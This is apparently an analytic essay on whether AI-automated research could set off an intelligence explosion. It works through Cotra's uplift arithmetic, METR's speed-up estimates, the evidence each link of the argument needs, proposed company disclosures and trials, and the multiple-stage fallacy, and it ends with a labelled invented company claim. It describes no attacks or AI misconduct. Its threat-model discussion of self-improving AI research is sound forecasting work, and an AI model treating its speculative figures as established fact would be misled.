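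Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

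Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. She assumes that the two have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Because ideas then run out faster, the labour uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She suggests that the uplift may now be around 10 times, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

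The arithmetic is sound. In Cotra's model, doubling the pace of AI progress requires each researcher to do several times as much, because only part of that progress depends on labour. People often misread METR's result as meaning that each researcher now does twice as much. With the one-third weight for labour that Ho and Whitfill use, the required uplift would be even larger. It would be the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

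Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. The agreement adds little support, since METR considers the reports very weak evidence and her figure could easily be several times higher or lower. In the simple Jones model, with equal weights for labour and experiments, keeping algorithmic progress at double its old pace for six months requires a 12-fold labour uplift by the end. A full year requires a 36-fold uplift, which is more than even Anthropic's staff claim. This shortfall fits METR's view that something other than AI caused much of the acceleration in late 2025, and suggests AI has been the main driver for only part of the year.

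Cotra's forecast also depends on the pace of progress continuing to rise quickly. The table shows how much progress the next 12 months would bring if they began at twice the old pace.

| How often the pace doubles again | Years of old-pace progress in the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Never | 2 |
| Every 12 months | 2.9 |
| Every 6 months | 4.3 |
| Every 3 months | 11 |
| Every 6 weeks | About 135 |

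Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people alone would need about 118 years to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Even if Anthropic already had a superhuman coder, the pace of progress would have to double roughly every six weeks to reach superintelligence within a year by that estimate. Suppose the pace tripled over the past year, the most favourable case above that is consistent with a twofold average, and triples again over the next. The coming year would then bring about 5.5 years of progress at the pace of a year ago, which would be extraordinarily fast but only a small fraction of 118 years.

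The 118-year figure is mostly guesswork, and a less demanding definition of superintelligence would shorten the distance. In a loop above the threshold, doubling times would also keep shrinking, so a calculation based on past doubling times could badly underestimate its speed. Cotra is therefore right to take the possibility seriously. But METR's data contain at most one or two doublings of the pace, too few to show whether the next would take a year or a few weeks.

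thezvi describes a slightly different extrapolation, in which full RSI may be less than a year away. He also quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that extends Anthropic's index of the research Claude leads and arrives at nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Both concern who does the research, so even if Todd's date is right, it says little about how fast progress would be after that.

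## What a report would have to show to justify the step

METR's estimate of a doubled pace and Anthropic's index of the research Claude leads are evidence about different links in the argument. Anyone who reports that RSI is near or far off has to say which link the evidence supports and what supports the others.

### One standard for both sides

A claim of either kind needs to state which sense of RSI it uses, what range of work it covers, a date and a baseline. "Twice as fast" means little without a starting period, because choosing a slow one makes the present look better. The claim also needs to define uplift. Cotra uses "10-fold uplift" to mean that a researcher gets ten days of work done in each calendar day. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would achieve less, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

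An argument for an intelligence explosion fails if any one of its links fails. But a sceptic has to show that a link does fail, not just that nobody has shown it to hold. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill list several bottlenecks that could stall an acceleration, and they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. A possible bottleneck is a reason for doubt, but forecasting that AI progress won't accelerate requires measuring how much the bottleneck limits it. Reassuring reports can have the same problem. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

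| Link | Claim to state | Measurement that bears on it | Result that would count against it | Common substitute that does not suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the research | Which tasks AI does as well as skilled people at equal cost, and how much of the research they make up | Comparisons of AI and people on real projects; AI's share of technical advances, weighted by size | People still find, or have to rescue, most of the advances that matter | AI's share of code; benchmark scores |
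| More research speeds progress | How much faster algorithms improve if labour grows and chips do not | Trials that vary labour and compute separately | Ten times the labour finds hardly any more improvements | Counts of agents, tokens or experiments |
| Each gain pays for the next | How much each new model adds to research, and how much it would have to add | Trials that compare successive models, plus an estimate of the returns to research | Each new model adds less than the threshold | Total uplift compared with having no AI; one fast year |
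| The loop runs far enough | How large the total gain will be, and how long it will take | Gain and time for each generation; room for improvement in each part of training | Gains shrink or bottlenecks tighten well short of the level claimed | An extended trend line; an assumed distance to the limit |

Anyone who denies a link needs the result in the fourth column, and the opposite result counts against them.

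Benchmark scores are the most common substitute. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of automation and explain that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. They also expect companies to publish strong results willingly and perhaps to leave out weak ones. A company can guard against this by choosing its measures before it sees the results and publishing the same ones every time.

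Assumptions about the distance to the limit are harder to spot, because they can reappear as the output of a model. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, once AI has taken over AI research, efficiency can still rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The report feeds this range into a simulation covering thousands of combinations of assumptions, but no number of combinations can provide evidence for the range itself.

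A report also has to address rival explanations and the ways its estimate could be too high or too low. At Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation and warned that its index might exaggerate the speed-up. According to Infobae, it also thought the figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

### What companies could publish

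Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most and that companies could feasibly share. Most of these data bear on whether each gain is enough to produce the next, which is the link in the argument with the least direct evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues first ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, which outsiders could estimate if they knew the training compute of models released since 2024. Combined with the growth of research effort, this rate would give the returns to research, which determine the threshold that each new model has to meet. They also want estimates at several sizes of training run. If this year's methods beat last year's by a factor of 3 in large runs but only 1.5 in small ones, some of the gain depends on scale, and a self-improvement loop on fixed compute would be weaker than the headline figure implies.

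The second request is for research spending by input, which would show how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth rate by its share of spending, because a company that spends its money well will spend most on the inputs that contribute most. A company could instead publish its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays. If spending triples while prices fall by a quarter, effort has grown fourfold. No ready-made index exists, because chip prices fall quickly and researchers' pay does not.

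The third is for spending on inference compute for research, which affects two parts of the calculation. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple in a year, while the inference compute that runs AI researchers grows 30-fold. The table shows the results if inference accounts for 10 or 30 per cent of research spending. The last column uses the earlier estimate that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers.

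| Inference share of spending | Growth in research effort | Returns to research | Effort each ECI point has to add | Effort each point does add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 times | 0.83 | 19% | 1.5–3% |
| 30% | 6 times | 0.61 | 25% | 4.5–9% |

A larger share raises the threshold, because the company has used more effort to get the same progress, but it raises the contribution of each new model by more. With the larger share, the loop has roughly 20 to 35 per cent of the strength it needs, compared with 10 to 15 per cent with the smaller one. Someone who knew only how fast token use was growing couldn't tell these cases apart.

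The last major request is for direct measures of what AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances. These would inform the first link, and also the third if a company tracked them from model to model. Each advance should be weighted by its size. Suppose a new training run used 15 changes found by AI, each of which made training 1 per cent more efficient, and five found by people, each worth 20 per cent. AI would have found 75 per cent of the changes but supplied only about 14 per cent of the total gain. Many advances will be joint work between people and AI, so a company would need a separate category for them. Anthropic already records which staff contributed which advances, so such a count looks feasible.

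Chan and colleagues would add data from time-tracking software on how researchers divide their time. This would help estimate *p*, the share of working time in Amdahl's law, and show whether time saved on coding goes into checking AI's work. They warn that no single measure is enough. Compute's share of research spending, for example, could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because experiments have become larger.

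Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, and redaction has already hidden much of the evidence at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share such figures with outside auditors or report them confidentially to governments, which might then publish industry totals. Those totals would be enough to estimate the returns to research, but not to detect a strong loop inside one company.

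### Trials that would settle more than surveys

Published data can still leave the causes unclear. Whitfill and Wu reached two opposite conclusions about compute from the same spending records, and a rise in experiments at OpenAI could have come from using agents or from adding chips. A company could avoid this problem by changing one input at random and holding the others fixed.

**Access to stronger models.** Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of the gain from extra capability. The third link depends on the difference between one model and the next, but METR's 2025 trial compared developers with and without AI tools. Whenever a company finishes a model, it could test this difference by randomly choosing which teams get the new model first. It would give every team the same experimental compute and measure the efficiency gains each team found.

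The gain from a single model may be too small to detect. If results vary so much between researchers that the standard deviation equals the average, a trial would need about 800 researchers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent gain. If the two models were five ECI points apart, the threshold would imply a doubling of research effort, and about 40 researchers in each group would be enough. However, an average over five points can hide a recent rise. Teams talk to each other, so discoveries made with the stronger model may help the comparison group and make the gain look smaller than it is.

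Chan and colleagues propose a related trial that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same tasks. If mixed teams do no better than AI alone, people no longer add anything to that kind of work. The results depend heavily on which tasks are chosen, because vague, long projects favour mixed teams and well-specified ones favour AI.

**Labour and compute.** A company could test how far research labour can replace chips by giving teams random amounts of each. The size of the change matters a great deal. The table uses the CES function with equal weights and fixed compute.

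| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2 times the labour | Output with 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 |

Doubling the labour would hardly distinguish an elasticity of 0.5, which implies a low ceiling on progress, from an elasticity of 2, which implies no ceiling. Increasing the labour tenfold would distinguish them clearly. Companies could do this by running ten times as many agents, though few could hire ten times as many people for a trial.

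A trial that varies the number of agents can't replace one that varies the model, because its result would hold only for agents of the quality tested. Ho and Whitfill remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

The table also shows how much a company could learn from the cheapest option, a survey asking research managers how much progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Expecting no gain from doubling the researchers would imply an elasticity of zero, while expecting 47 per cent more progress would imply Whitfill and Wu's other estimate, 2.58. Managers could probably tell these two apart, but nobody could reliably distinguish a gain of 33 per cent from one of 46 per cent by intuition. If managers expect only 1.6 times the progress from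 doubling both, that would imply that researchers are duplicating each other's work and that λ is about 0.7. The survey could help a company plan a trial, but it would be a poor basis for a public claim about an intelligence explosion.

### Multiplying the premises

A report with good evidence for each premise would still have to estimate how likely they are to all be true. Suppose that an argument for an intelligence explosion by some date has five premises: AI becomes able to do the research, companies let it, more research speeds progress despite limited chips, each gain is enough to produce the next, and the loop runs far enough. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. A reader could therefore find every premise likely and still have to conclude that an explosion by that date probably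 won't happen.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this arithmetic the multiple-stage fallacy. His main objection, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes, is that people have to estimate each probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises have turned out true. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by his existing view of Trump, instead of imagining how that view would change if he saw Trump win the earlier ones. He adds that even people who know about this problem find it hard to update far enough on a success they have only imagined.

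The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that AI research is the kind of work that suits AI. If it is, each of the five premises has a 95 per cent chance of being true, and otherwise 45 per cent. Each premise on its own still has an 80 per cent chance, but the chance that all five are true is now 55 per cent. Anyone who saw the first four come true should give the fifth a 94 per cent chance.

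People may also be too reluctant to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of prediction markets in late March 2016, which gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. That implied something like an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Someone who refuses to go as high as 90 per cent for any stage can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages, and the entry warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so. For example, a premise with an 80 per cent chance could consist of four smaller steps with about a 95 per cent chance each. Giving each step 80 per cent instead would cut the premise to 41 per cent without any new evidence.

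A chain also covers only one route to the predicted acceleration. If the research loop has a 33 per cent chance of causing it, and a loop through revenue and new chips has an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one does is 46 per cent. But the second route counts only if the forecast allows enough years to build the factories. Adding routes can mislead as easily as adding stages, because this calculation assumes the routes are independent. Ten routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a total of 65 per cent, but that total is wrong if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption.

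These replies show that 33 per cent may be too low, but they don't justify an argument that supports only its first premise. An explosion by a given route can't be more likely than the least likely premise on that route. Premises can also work against each other, which can make the true figure lower than the product of their separate probabilities. For example, if AI progress comes mostly from running many experiments, AI can take over the research more easily because it needs less judgment, but a shortage of chips would hold the research back more. If five premises each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, and nothing is known about how they are related, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent.

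Critics of the multiplication are therefore right to object when someone has used unconditional probabilities, split a premise for effect or ignored another route to the same conclusion. But its defenders are right that several likely premises don't make the conclusion equally likely. The earlier calculation combining Clark's 60 per cent with Davidson's 50 per cent avoids the main error, because Davidson's figure already assumes full automation. A forecaster can check any chain by also estimating the conclusion directly. If the two answers differ widely, at least one of the estimates needs rechecking.

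### A model claim

The company, models and figures in the following paragraph are all invented. They show how a short public claim could cover every link.

> AI is speeding up research at Larkfield, but the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration without growth in staff and chips. During 2027 Larkfield's algorithms became 3 times as efficient, while research effort, weighted by spending, grew 3.5 times. AI systems working alone supplied 18 per cent of the efficiency gain, and people chose the research directions. When randomly chosen teams received ten times as many agents but no extra chips, they found 2.2 times as much improvement, so compute already limits the value of extra labour. In a second randomised trial, teams with the Lark 4 model found 36 per cent more improvement than teams with Lark 3, which scores four ECI points lower. That is a gain of 8 per cent per point,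 with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 12. Sustaining an acceleration through feedback alone would take about 18 per cent per point, assuming that returns to research stay at their present level and that twice the effort finds twice the improvement. Improvements from both groups carried over to full training runs about equally often. Training compute grew no faster in 2027 than in 2026. The last three generations took five months each, and Larkfield makes no forecast beyond the next two. An outside auditor has checked the confidential records behind these figures. Larkfield will repeat the second trial with Lark 5 and publish the result whatever it is. A gain of 18 per cent or more per point would overturn the conclusion that the feedback is too weak.
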